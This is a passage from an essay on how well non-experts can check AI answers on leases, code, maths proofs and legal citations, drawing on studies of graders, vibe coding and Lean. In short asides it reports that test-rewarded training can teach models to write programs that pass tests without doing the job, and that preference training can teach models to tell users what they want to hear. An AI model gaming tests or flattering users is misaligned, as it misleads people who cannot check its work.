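Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) describes a situation closer to the novice's. It contrasts his views with those of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Wentworth took Christiano to believe that checking solutions is generally easy, though some readers said this misrepresented Christiano's view. Wentworth thinks that if he deeply researched almost any object in his house, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, he would find that it made his life worse in some way he hadn't noticed and would gladly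 have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't know to look for these flaws, they don't choose products that avoid them, and manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

He gave the example of sitting at a desk until his neck hurt. The chair and screen were badly placed, but he adjusted to them without noticing, and the pain came hours later. He then had to work out the cause. Another reader gave examples with much longer delays, including hydrogenated vegetable oil, which people made and sold for a long time before it stopped seeming like a good idea.

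Readers objected that none of this makes checking harder than producing. A person can tell that a chair is comfortable, or that a bottle doesn't leak, without being able to make either. Noticing a subtle defect in a refrigerator is still much easier than building a better one. Wentworth conceded that most things have some desirable features that buyers can easily check, but complained that those features rarely include everything that matters to buyers. Their checks have low coverage, like those of the nursing students who watched the gloves and missed the swabs.

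Both claims can be true, but the one about coverage matters more to a novice. The baker was never going to write her own legal answer, so she has little reason to care whether checking one is easier than writing one. She is choosing between relying on the AI, paying a lawyer and doing without an answer, so she needs to know how many errors she will miss. It is unclear how large the gaps in coverage usually are. Wentworth's estimate that most household goods have serious hidden faults is his own judgement, and he said that testing it properly would be possible but costly. One reader had the opposite impression, that learning more about popular products mostly turned up good features.

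### The flawed evaluator

Wentworth's buyer overlooks faults, and David Dunning has argued that people also overlook excellence. He calls this the problem of the "flawed evaluator" in *On Identifying Human Capital* (2015), a review of research on how people judge expertise. Most people who judge others' expertise have gaps in their own, so they often fail to recognise superior ideas and unusually able people. Dunning suggests that organisations therefore have trouble identifying their best experts and advice.

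A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a student marks other people's multiple-choice grammar tests by comparing them with her own answers, of which 9 out of 20 are right. She gives a perfect paper 9 out of 20, because it agrees with hers on only those nine questions, and she gives full marks to a paper that copies her answers exactly. The better the paper, the more of its right answers she marks wrong. Real graders are less mechanical, and in the Coursera web-design course even the weakest students noticed excellent work, although they had a rubric that described what to look for.

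The model applies only to people who already have an answer in mind. A novice who believes that landlords can always pass on repair costs may reject a correct answer because it contradicts her belief, which gives her a high false alarm rate. A novice with no opinion has nothing to compare the answer with, so she has a low catch rate instead.

Asking more people doesn't necessarily help. Dunning warns that organisations may rely on the "wisdom of crowds" when too few people can identify the best idea, and so be misled. Suppose each person, judging independently, has a 40% chance of picking the better of two proposals. A majority vote among eleven such people picks the better one about a quarter of the time, and a vote among 101 does so only about one time in fifty, so the group is wrong more often than any one member. Voting differs from the discussions that Trouche and colleagues studied,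 where one student with a good argument could win over a whole group.

### Why a fluent answer seems right

People who can't judge an answer's claims still form an impression of its quality, usually from how clear and coherent it is and how sure the writer seems. Writing a clear and detailed explanation of repair clauses normally takes some knowledge of them, so it is reasonable to treat clarity as evidence of knowledge when the writer is human.

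Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the answers the baker gets from people are wrong, and that 80% of the right answers but only 20% of the wrong ones are clear. If she rejects every unclear answer, she has a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%, and about 2.7% of the answers she accepts are wrong. Now suppose she asks an AI that is also wrong 10% of the time but writes 99% of its answers clearly, whether they are right or wrong. The same rule now has a catch rate and a false alarm rate of 1% each, and 10% of the answers she accepts are wrong, so the rule no longer helps her tell right answers from wrong ones.

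A model's stated confidence has a similar problem. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2024 survey of research on how well language models estimate their own certainty. Ranges that models gave as 99% likely to contain the right answer contained it only 65% of the time on average. Newer models may do better.

Trust in what other people say adds to the effect. In an interview, *David Dunning* (Powell, 2024), Dunning said that people learn to assume that what others tell them is true, which makes them gullible but also makes civilisation possible. He and his colleagues found that most people would give money to an anonymous stranger even when they thought they probably wouldn't get it back, apparently because refusing would insult the stranger. An AI can't be insulted in the same way, so that motive may not carry over, but the habit of believing a well-phrased statement might,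 since people learned it long before they had machines to talk to.

Training may also strengthen the cue. Developers often train models on people's choices between two answers, and Liu and colleagues note that models trained this way can learn to tell users what they want to hear. If the people choosing can't tell which answer is right, training will reward the one that sounds better.

A novice can usually check some of an AI's answer against a document, but doing so can mislead her. Liu and colleagues imagine a senior engineer, Alice, who uses an AI to review code. She can check what it reports about a piece of software by reading the manual, but no manual covers its judgement that one design suits her company better than another. They conclude that no current method can verify such reasoning, which seems too strong, since Alice can draw on her own experience and see how the design works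 out. The baker has no such experience. She can confirm that the AI quoted her lease word for word, but the accurate quotation may well make her more confident in its reading of "repair", which she still cannot check.

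## What running the code tells someone who cannot program

Code seems to offer novices the best chance of escaping the double curse, because anyone can press "run". *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), a blog post on checking AI answers, lists code among the tasks that are easy to check, but describes large systems as checkable only "to an extent", using many AI-written tests.

A successful run shows that the program didn't crash. If the user knows what the output should be, she can also tell whether the program is right on the case she tried. But she usually wants to know whether it will be right on cases nobody has tried, and successful runs are evidence of that only if the cases she tried are representative of the rest.

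### A leap-year program

Suppose the baker asks an AI for a program that checks whether a given year is a leap year, and the AI writes one that tests only whether the year is divisible by 4. She tries 2023, 2024 and 2028, and gets "no", "yes" and "yes", all correct. But a year that ends a century is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so the program wrongly returns "yes" for 1900 and 2100.

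Nothing in her first three runs would lead her to try 1900. The program is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so she could test the birth year of every living person without finding a mistake. Picking years at random would hardly help, since the program is wrong for only three years out of every 400. If she picked ten years at random from a 400-year stretch, she would have about a 7% chance of finding a mistake, and she would need to try 83 different years for an even chance.

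The knowledge she lacks here is about calendars, not programming. A historian who has never programmed might test 1900 first, while a professional programmer who has forgotten the century rule would not. Half-remembering the rule can be worse than not knowing it, because someone who believes that century years are never leap years would reject a correct program for saying that 2000 was one.

The baker could find the mistake without knowing the rule. If she had the program list every leap year from 1800 to 2200 and compared the result with a published list, the two lists would differ on 1800, 1900, 2100 and 2200. This check depends on a published list of right answers, and there isn't one for the holiday pay her staff are owed, which is why she would want a program to work it out.

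The mistake won't affect her if she is planning next year's shifts. But if she is working out the weekdays in her great-grandfather's order book for 1900, the program will add a 29 February that didn't exist, and every date after it will be off by one day.

### What people do after pressing run

In 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" to mean describing a program to an AI and accepting the result without paying attention to the code. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who do this, split equally among non-developers, novice developers and professionals. Respondents in all three groups typically agreed that they usually run the code once to see if it works.

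Professionals and non-developers also tended to agree, to a similar degree, that AI-generated code sometimes looks correct but behaves incorrectly, but they differed in how they said they dealt with it. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI code before using it, and the only people who said they never check were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to say that they sometimes give up on fixing a problem because they can't understand the AI's code. People who spent more hours writing code without AI said they checked more often, and once Fawzy and colleagues took such habits into account, a person's group made no significant difference. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their checking and did not measure whether it caught anything.

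Whether people run tests also depends on whether there is anything to run. Nizamani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields*, asked 211 students on one American course how they had checked AI output in seven assignments. Of those who used AI, 87.8% said they tested its output in an algorithms assignment, which required them to write tests anyway, compared with 27.5% in a report on the usability of an interface. In each assignment, between 71% and 82% said they had checked the answer by thinking it through, which is the check the double curse weakens.

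A crash is the only result that needs no interpretation, and crashes are common. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), a study of tools for making maps, the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot at least once gave over half of the participants code that produced no map. The failure was obvious, but their follow-up requests tended to fail too, because they could not identify the underlying error and the AI was unlikely to correct it without help. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) describes an extreme case from a study of livestreamed coding sessions, in which one user pasted 31 error messages in a row back to the AI.

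Still, a user who gets stuck this way at least knows she has no working program. The greater risk is a wrong program that runs. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) found that the studies it reviewed most often reported functional bugs, where the program does the wrong thing, and stability bugs, such as crashes. Running the code can reveal both kinds, so the pattern may partly reflect how researchers look for bugs.

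### Beginners who are handed the tests

Beginners do well when somebody else has chosen the tests. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students on an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. The students described a task in English, an AI wrote the program, and the system ran it against the course's tests. If the program failed, the student saw which test it failed. If it passed, the system usually replaced it with a version containing a small deliberate bug, such as counting each negative number twice, and the student saw that version fail.

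Students finished nearly 90% of the 2,636 tasks they started. When the first program they received had a planted bug, they got past it at the next attempt 90% of the time, compared with 51% when the AI's own program was faulty. Planted bugs were easier partly because the system added them only after the student's description had produced a correct program. Fixing one typically meant changing about four characters.

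These students did not have to spot the AI's mistakes themselves, because the course had warned them to expect some and the tests showed when one had occurred. Pădurean and colleagues therefore measured how well beginners can repair a program after a good check has failed it. The equivalent in the leap-year example would be giving the baker the year 1900 and the right answer for it. The students also chose which tasks to attempt, since they needed only two out of five for credit, and the 214 who tried the hardest one, adding binary numbers, succeeded about half the time.

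### When the program runs and the answer is wrong

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied ten marketing and sales professionals who had no professional experience in programming or data science and no tests to rely on. Each was given eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from an imaginary television company. An AI had rewritten the code for each analysis until it ran without errors, so checking for crashes would not have exposed any remaining mistakes. The participants saw a plain-English account of the method and results, which Virk and Liu had checked against the code. A highlighted note on each task warned that the AI often made mistakes, and the three people who did best at finding them earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 fee.

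They still missed serious flaws, including some that nobody spotted. One task asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI had tried only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. In another task, the AI looked for the best level of spending on things like advertising but considered only amounts the company had spent before. Nobody objected, though a marketing professional would know that a company can raise its budget. Most also missed that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored the time of year.

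Participants were better at finding mistakes in what the AI had written than at noticing what it had left out. One participant also criticised a correct choice, arguing that the AI should have used more of its data to test a model than to build it.

Non-programmers can find some of the flaws in a data analysis. The ten people found many real ones between them, including technical ones, and they might have found more if they could have rerun the analysis with different prices. But the flaws they missed suggest that knowing the subject is not enough. They knew about budgets and holiday sales, but many of them did not apply that knowledge to an unfamiliar kind of analysis. Likewise, a historian looking at the leap-year program might not think of 1900, even though she knows the rule.

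### Apps that people can see working

People often use AI to build apps with buttons and screens, which should be easier to check because the results are visible. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) describes such apps as a natural fit for vibe coding because looking at one is easier than building it, as with Wei's copy of Instagram. In that study, though, people who had done better in computer science were also better at vibe coding. They may have described their apps more clearly as well as checked them better.

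*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes an encouraging case in which a primary-school teacher wrote a specification for an app, had Google's AI Studio build it, tested it, and corrected its bugs, all in Romanian. The tool made significant mistakes, but she got the app she needed without expert help. Writing the specification first probably helped, because it gave her something to compare the app with. However, she was already skilled with software and is one of the paper's authors, and one success doesn't prove that non-programmers can do this.

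People learn little about whether an app is safe by using it normally. Suppose the baker's new website takes cake orders and pastes each customer's name straight into a database command. Orders from Smith and Patel arrive correctly, but someone who types database code in place of a name may be able to read or delete everyone else's orders. A customer named O'Brien could expose the flaw by accident, because the apostrophe can cut the command short and cause an error. A programmer would probably recognise what that error means, while the baker might just think the site has trouble with apostrophes.

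Fawzy and colleagues cite *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) for the finding that users tend to rate AI-generated code as more secure than it is. The novice lacks the programming knowledge to test for this kind of flaw. However well she knows cake orders, she has no reason to type database code into the name box.

### Asking the AI for the tests

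If choosing tests is the hard part, an AI could propose them. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, a tool that shows the user possible tests, only some of which match what she wants, and uses her answers to help clarify what the program should do. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues studied how using TiCoder affects Python developers' judgement of AI-generated code.

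A proposed test can raise a question the baker would never have thought of. If the AI proposes checking whether 1900 counts as a leap year, she can look it up. But an AI that treats every fourth year as a leap year might never propose that test, or might write one that expects 1900 to be a leap year. The program would then pass the test because both contain the same mistake.

She would also have to judge the proposed tests correctly, which even programmers find difficult. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, short functions with AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if a stated condition, here about the function's result, is false. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49%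 of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident either way, and the researchers found no evidence that more experienced programmers did better.

One function listed the numbers that two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the incorrect assertion gave the answer as [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion caught the mistake, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it. Someone who approves a bad assertion like this can then reject a correct program or ask the AI to "fix" it.

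The programmers had a catch rate of 49% and a false alarm rate of 26%. If 10% of an AI's proposed tests were wrong and a user judged them as accurately as the programmers did, about 7% of the tests she accepted would still be wrong, and she would have rejected about a quarter of the good ones. But an assertion is a general statement, and a single example such as "1900 is not a leap year" is easier to judge. The programmers also had to judge the assertions by reading them, and running them on a few inputs might have helped.

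People who saw an assertion with an AI-written comment explaining it in plain English were no more accurate overall than people who saw no comment. When the comment left out part of what the assertion required, people were less accurate than those who saw an exact comment and more confident than those who saw none.

Virk and Liu had more success with a simpler change. In a second survey, they presented the AI's method as separate steps, and eight of nine people noticed that the AI had tried only one price, compared with five of ten before. When they also listed two alternatives to each of the AI's choices, only four of nine noticed this. Two participants said the alternatives were too technical. But people who saw alternatives found the most flaws on four of the other tasks, and the groups were small, so it is hard to tell whether alternatives help.

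Another approach is to show what the program is doing as it runs. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2023) tested an editor that displays the values inside a program next to its code. In such an editor, the baker would see the leap-year program divide 1900 by 4, get no remainder and output "yes". She could learn from this that the program checks nothing else, but she would recognize the mistake only if she knew that the leap-year rule involves more than dividing by 4.

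### When experts choose the tests

Experts also write flawed tests. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 real programming problems. It counts an AI's solution as correct if it passes a set of tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an audit, published by OpenAI in February 2026, of 138 problems that AI models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or one in six of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions, so some of the models' apparent failures were false alarms.

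A program can also pass its tests without doing the job. One that answers "yes" for 2024 and 2028 and "no" for every other year would pass all three of the baker's tests. Training that rewards a model for passing tests can teach it to write less obvious versions of such a program, as *The Verification Horizon* argued. If the baker gives the AI her three years and tells it to keep trying until the program gets them right, passing them becomes weaker evidence that the program works. She would learn more by holding back a few years and trying them only after the AI has finished.

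### A study that would settle it

None of these studies measures how much running a program tells a novice. The Auckland students had tests chosen for them, Virk and Liu's participants could not run anything, and Kaufman and colleagues studied programmers. In an earlier study of beginners that Virk and Liu mention, Feldman and Anderson (2024) judged the code on their participants' behalf. *Vibe coding* (2025), an analysis of videos of people vibe coding, concluded that expertise is essential, but none of its videos showed a non-programmer.

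A better study would ask people who can't program to judge programs, half of them right and half wrong, on a subject that only some participants know. For example, payroll clerks and shop assistants could judge programs that calculate holiday pay. Some of the wrong programs would crash, some would give wrong answers for ordinary employees, and others would fail only in unusual cases, such as an employee who changed their hours halfway through the year. A few would calculate the pay correctly but let anyone with the link see everyone's salary.

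The researchers would randomly assign each person to read the AI's explanation, run the program on cases of their own choice, or run it on cases chosen by a payroll expert. Like Ferdowsi and colleagues, they would compare people's beliefs about the code with whether it was correct, which gives a catch rate and a false alarm rate for each group and each kind of mistake. The groups would have to be larger than Virk and Liu's. Reliably distinguishing a 50% catch rate from a 65% one takes about 170 judgements of wrong programs per group, and more if each person makes several.

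If running the program helped the clerks but not the shop assistants find the unusual failures, then running code would be an easy check mainly for people who know the subject. If the expert's cases brought both groups up to the same level, novices would mostly lack good tests, which someone else could supply. If the clerks did no better than the shop assistants even when they could run the program themselves, people would need help applying what they already know. Virk and Liu's results make this last outcome a real possibility.

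## Checking a proof or a worked solution without being able to write one

Unlike answers about the baker's lease, mathematical answers are usually right or wrong without a court having to decide. But checking the argument for an answer can take far more knowledge than checking the answer itself.

### Answers and arguments

Suppose the baker wants a tray that is 10 cm longer than it is wide, with an area of 1,200 square centimetres. An AI turns this into the equation *w*² + 10*w* − 1,200 = 0, where *w* is the width, and gives the answer 30. She may not remember how to solve such equations, but she can replace *w* with 30 and see that 900 + 300 − 1,200 is 0.

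The equation also has the solution −40, since 1,600 − 400 − 1,200 is 0, but a width can't be negative. Substitution shows that a number solves the equation, but not that it is the only solution or that the equation describes the tray. Here she can easily check the answer against the tray's area, because 30 × 40 is 1,200.

An argument often gives her nothing to substitute. Elkouby (2025), in *False Proofs*, presents a familiar "proof" that 1 = 2:

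1. Let *a* and *b* be two equal numbers, so *a* = *b*.
2. Multiply both sides by *a*: *a*² = *ab*.
3. Subtract *b*² from both sides: *a*² − *b*² = *ab* − *b*².
4. Factorise: (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*).
5. Divide both sides by *a* − *b*: *a* + *b* = *b*.
6. Since *a* equals *b*, this means 2*b* = *b*, so 2 = 1.

The mistake is in line 5, which divides both sides by *a* − *b*. Because *a* equals *b*, this is division by zero, which has no meaning. A reader who knows this rule can spot the mistake in seconds, but to one who doesn't, the division looks as valid as the multiplication in line 2.

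She could still find the bad line by trying numbers. If *a* and *b* are both 3, line 4 becomes 0 × 6 = 3 × 0, which is true, and line 5 becomes 6 = 3, which is false. She then knows where the argument fails, though not why. But she has a reason to look only because she already knows that 1 is not 2.

The same mistake can also lead to a believable answer. Someone solving *x*² = 4*x* might divide both sides by *x* and get *x* = 4. Substituting 4 gives 16 = 16, so the answer passes that check. But 0 is also a solution, and dividing by *x* removed it.

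### Students reading proofs

Trying examples doesn't help when the conclusion is true and only the argument for it is bad. Selden and Selden (2003) studied this situation in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*. Their subjects were eight American undergraduates, all mathematics students or future mathematics teachers, who were four or five weeks into a course on writing proofs. The theorem was that for any positive whole number *n*, if *n*² is a multiple of 3, then so is *n*. The students first tried to prove it themselves, and two succeeded. All eight then read four arguments that earlier students had handed in and decided whether each was a proof.

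Only one was. Its author noted that a number that isn't a multiple of 3 must be 1 or 2 more than one, and showed by algebra that its square is then always 1 more than a multiple of 3. (For example, 4² is 15 + 1 and 5² is 24 + 1.) The other three failed in different ways:

- One went straight from "*n* × *n* is a multiple of 3" to "*n* is a multiple of 3" without giving a reason. Replacing 3 with 4 shows that it needs one, because 6 × 6 is a multiple of 4 and 6 is not.
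- One assumed that *n* is a multiple of 3 and concluded that *n*² is, which is the theorem backwards.
- One treated odd and even numbers separately, which has nothing to do with multiples of 3, and made several algebra mistakes along the way.

The eight students each judged four arguments, and at first they were right in 15 of the 32 cases, wrong in 8 and unsure in 9. They rejected the faulty arguments in 10 of 24 cases (42%). Nobody rejected the real proof, though three were unsure about it. The backwards argument misled the most students, with four accepting it and two rejecting it. One student said she liked it and could see it better than the others.

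The students mostly checked line by line and rarely asked whether the lines together proved the theorem. Most of them spent a long time on one line of the odd-and-even argument that contained four mistakes, none of which affected whether the argument was a proof.

The interviewer asked questions and explained some conventions of proof writing, but never told the students which arguments were proofs. The students did better after a second reading, judging 26 of the 32 cases correctly. The share of flawed arguments they caught rose to 75%, and all eight students accepted the real proof. One student went from one correct judgement to four, although she had not managed to prove the theorem herself. After half a minute of silence, she announced that the backwards argument wasn't a proof.

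Her case shows that a person can check a proof she couldn't write, but it is hard to say what caused the improvement. The interviewer was also the students' teacher, and no comparison group reread the arguments on its own. Much of the gain came from the students no longer being allowed to answer "unsure" at the end, as the number of wrong judgements fell only from 8 to 6. Being able to write the proof also seems to have helped, since only the two students who had proved the theorem recognised that the backwards argument proved its converse, the same theorem with its two halves swapped.

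A reader can also correctly reject a proof for a bad reason. *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) describes a 2005 study in which Weber and Lara Alcock gave 13 mathematics undergraduates a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six rejected it, but only two of them had a sound mathematical reason. Someone who rejects a flawed proof for a bad reason may also reject a valid one, and a study with one flawed proof cannot measure how often that happens. Weber also cites a 1989 study of trainee primary-school teachers, who tended to accept flawed arguments in the two-column layout of school geometry and to reject valid ones written as paragraphs.

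### How experts read the same arguments

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) tracked the eye movements of 18 first-year mathematics students and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University in England as they read Selden and Selden's four arguments and two others.

| Argument | Mathematicians who rejected it (of 12) | Students who rejected it (of 18) |
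|---|---|---|
| Odd and even numbers, many mistakes | 12 | 9 |
| The theorem backwards | 12 | 7 |
| Infinitely many primes of a certain kind, using a false claim | 12 | 10 |
| No reason given for the main step | 7 | 14 |
| The argument Selden and Selden counted as a proof | 5 | 7 |
| A calculus formula, with some assumptions left unstated | 6 | 7 |

Every mathematician rejected the three arguments with clear mistakes. The students rejected them in 26 of 54 cases (48%), and 39% of the students also rejected the argument that Selden and Selden counted as a proof. If 10% of an AI's proofs were wrong and a reader checked them as accurately as these students did, 8.6% of the proofs she accepted would still be wrong, and she would have rejected more than a third of the correct ones. These students had done well in mathematics at school and had completed two semesters of proof-based courses, so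 the baker would probably do no better.

The mathematicians disagreed about the other three. Five accepted the argument that gives no reason for its main step. That step is correct for 3 because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. A mathematician can supply this reason without noticing, and whether the writer should have stated it is partly a matter of convention. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, also found substantial disagreement when 109 research mathematicians judged a single calculus argument. An ordinary written proof therefore leaves some of the reasoning to its reader, and novices are the least able to supply it.

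The eye-tracking data fit this explanation. Students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians' eyes moved between lines about 50% more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reason that connects one line to the next.

Finding some mistakes takes only a little of this work. The argument about primes includes the claim that if a number leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, then at least one of its prime factors does too. This is true of 5 but not of the next such number, 9, whose only prime factor, 3, leaves remainder 3. Eight of the 18 students accepted the argument, though they could have refuted that claim by trying two numbers if they had thought to test it.

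In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023) asked 102 first- and second-year physics students to rate answers to three questions. They told the students that ChatGPT had written all the answers, but they had written one answer to each question themselves. The answers that ChatGPT did write all had faults. The students rated the researchers' answer as the most accurate on the two easier questions. On the hardest question, about fluid dynamics, a topic most of them didn't know, they rated one of ChatGPT's faulty answers just as highly.

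Current models would probably make far fewer mistakes on such questions. But if the remaining mistakes are mostly on harder questions, they will be in material that students know less well, where Dahlkemper and colleagues found students' judgement to be weakest.

### What a formal proof checker does

A formal proof checker is a program that tests every step of a proof written in its own language. In Lean, a widely used one, a person or an AI writes the theorem and then the proof. Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed logical rules from definitions, earlier theorems and axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. If a step is missing or wrong, Lean reports an error.

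Lean would reject the argument that 1 = 2 at line 5. The rule in Lean's mathematical library for cancelling a common factor from both sides of an equation requires a proof that the factor isn't zero. Here the factor is *a* − *b*, which is zero, so no such proof exists. The baker could run the file and see the error without having heard of the rule about zero. Lean would also reject the step from *n* × *n* to *n* until somebody added the fact about primes.

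Lean therefore does the part of the work that the students did badly. But it can't check whether the theorem stated in Lean is the one the reader has in mind. Suppose somebody accidentally wrote the theorem about multiples of 3 backwards, as "if *n* is a multiple of 3, then *n*² is". Lean would accept a correct proof of that version, and a reader who saw only that the file had passed would think the original theorem was proved.

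Other mismatches are harder to see. Lean would accept a proof that "if *a* is a number equal to *a* + 1, then 1 = 2", because no number meets the condition and so the statement is never false. In a long theorem, an impossible condition like this may go unnoticed among several reasonable ones. Lean's conventions can also surprise people. For example, subtracting a larger counting number from a smaller one gives 0. A theorem that *a* − *b* never exceeds 10 might seem to guarantee that two counts are close together, but it would still hold when *a* is 3 and *b* is 500.

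The proof can also rest on an extra axiom that its author added. A Lean command lists the axioms a proof depends on, but the reader has to know to run it and which axioms are normal. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, also asks whether anyone can prove that an automated prover's own claims are right. A faulty checker is probably a smaller worry for a novice than a wrongly worded theorem, because a bug in the checker would affect its many users, whereas each new theorem can contain a new mistake.

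In *Unpacking the Logic of Statements* (1995), Selden and Selden argued that students who can't work out the logical structure of a statement often can't ask or answer the questions needed to check its proof. They found that undergraduates had considerable difficulty translating informal statements into formal ones. A novice has to make much the same translation in the other direction to judge whether a Lean theorem states the intended claim.

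A formal proof still saves the checker a lot of work. A theorem's statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so an expert who would need weeks to write the proof may be able to check the statement in an afternoon, if the definitions are familiar. A novice can sometimes test the statement with numbers. If the baker had Lean calculate 3 − 500, she would get 0 and see that something was odd.

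### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026) reports that they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems. OpenAI says most results took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time. It also released Lean versions of many of the proofs.

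According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI says some of the others could contain issues and promises quick fixes. It will publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026) adds that a panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

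Problems appeared within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* (2026), citing the website Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses (the conditions a theorem assumes) and citations.

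Lean would catch a sign error that breaks an argument, because the next step would no longer follow. It would also expose a missing hypothesis if the theorem were false without it, because nobody could complete the proof. But if a hypothesis is stronger than it should be, Lean can accept a proof of a weaker result than the one stated in the manuscript's title. According to Techno-Science, the things specialists still have to check include overly strong assumptions and whether the result is new.

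Finding a proof can take longer than formalising it. In September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. A non-mathematician could rerun the Lean file, but would have to understand how it defines "well-behaved" to know whether its theorem matches the original problem.

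She has even less basis for judging the results without a Lean version. The undergraduates at Loughborough missed about half of the clear mistakes in arguments a few lines long, and these results are in full research papers. She would have to wait for specialists to check them, and the specialists now have hundreds of manuscripts to read.

### Whether a non-mathematician can rely on a checked proof

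How much a formal proof helps a novice check a claim depends on how often the formal theorem differs from the claim it is supposed to express, and on whether a non-mathematician would notice the difference.

OpenAI's manuscripts could help measure how often this happens. For each result with a Lean version, mathematicians who hadn't seen OpenAI's formal theorem would write their own from the English description. They would then try to derive their version from OpenAI's in a few lines of Lean. If they couldn't, the two theorems might differ in meaning, and other specialists would decide whether any difference mattered. The derivation has to be short because a long one might prove the result from scratch.

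If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 156 have a Lean version. Even if all 156 matched, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as about 2%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 matches in a row. If the rate were that low, a non-mathematician could reasonably rely on similar theorems from the same system without being able to read them.

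Researchers could test whether novices notice when a Lean theorem doesn't match its English version by using school arithmetic, which most people can understand. Each participant would see a theorem in English and a Lean version that had passed the checker. In half the cases, the Lean version would be backwards, contain an impossible condition or assume too much. Some participants would only read it, while others could also try numbers in it. If trying numbers helped participants catch more mismatches without causing many false alarms, people could do some of this checking themselves. Otherwise, they would need a mathematician to vouch for each theorem, though one mathematician's check could serve everyone who used that theorem.

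## Looking up the sources an AI gives

An AI can't give a formal proof of its answer about a lease or a medicine, but it can cite sources. Anyone can open the links, though how much a novice learns from them depends on what she is trying to find out.

### Four questions about a source

Suppose the AI tells the baker that she doesn't have to pay for the roof, and cites a decision in which a court supposedly interpreted "repair" in a way that favours her. She can ask four questions about the decision, each of which takes more knowledge to answer than the last.

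| Question | What she would do | What she would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Type the case into a free database of court decisions | Almost nothing |
| Does it say what the AI claims? | Read the decision and find the passage | How to tell the court's ruling from its summary of the losing side's argument |
| Is it reliable? | Find out whether a higher court has overturned it, and whether her local courts follow it | How courts rank, and where to look for later rulings |
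| Does it settle her question? | Compare the lease in the case with hers, and look for cases and clauses that point the other way | Roughly what a property lawyer knows |

The last question is almost the same as the one she first asked the AI, so the double curse fully applies to it. The same problem arises outside the law. A painkiller study can be real, accurately reported by the AI and published in a good journal, but if it tested only healthy people in their thirties, it provides little evidence about how the drug would affect someone's 85-year-old mother.

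*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), a guide from the non-profit Free Law Project, lists legal mistakes in much the same order. A free lookup tool is enough to catch a citation to a case that doesn't exist, but catching a real case that doesn't support the point takes a careful read. Finding out that a court has overturned a case usually takes a paid subscription. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case will notice an argument that hurts the client.

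Even the first question is easy to get wrong. If the baker's search finds nothing, the AI may have made the case up, or the free database may not include it.

### Made-up court cases

In 2023, two New York lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. Although the story was reported worldwide and looking up a case takes a minute or two, people kept citing made-up cases in court filings.

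The legal researcher Damien Charlotin started *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database, in 2025. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material an AI made up. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the count at 2,334 on 23 November 2026. The count leaves out filings whose made-up cases went unnoticed, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

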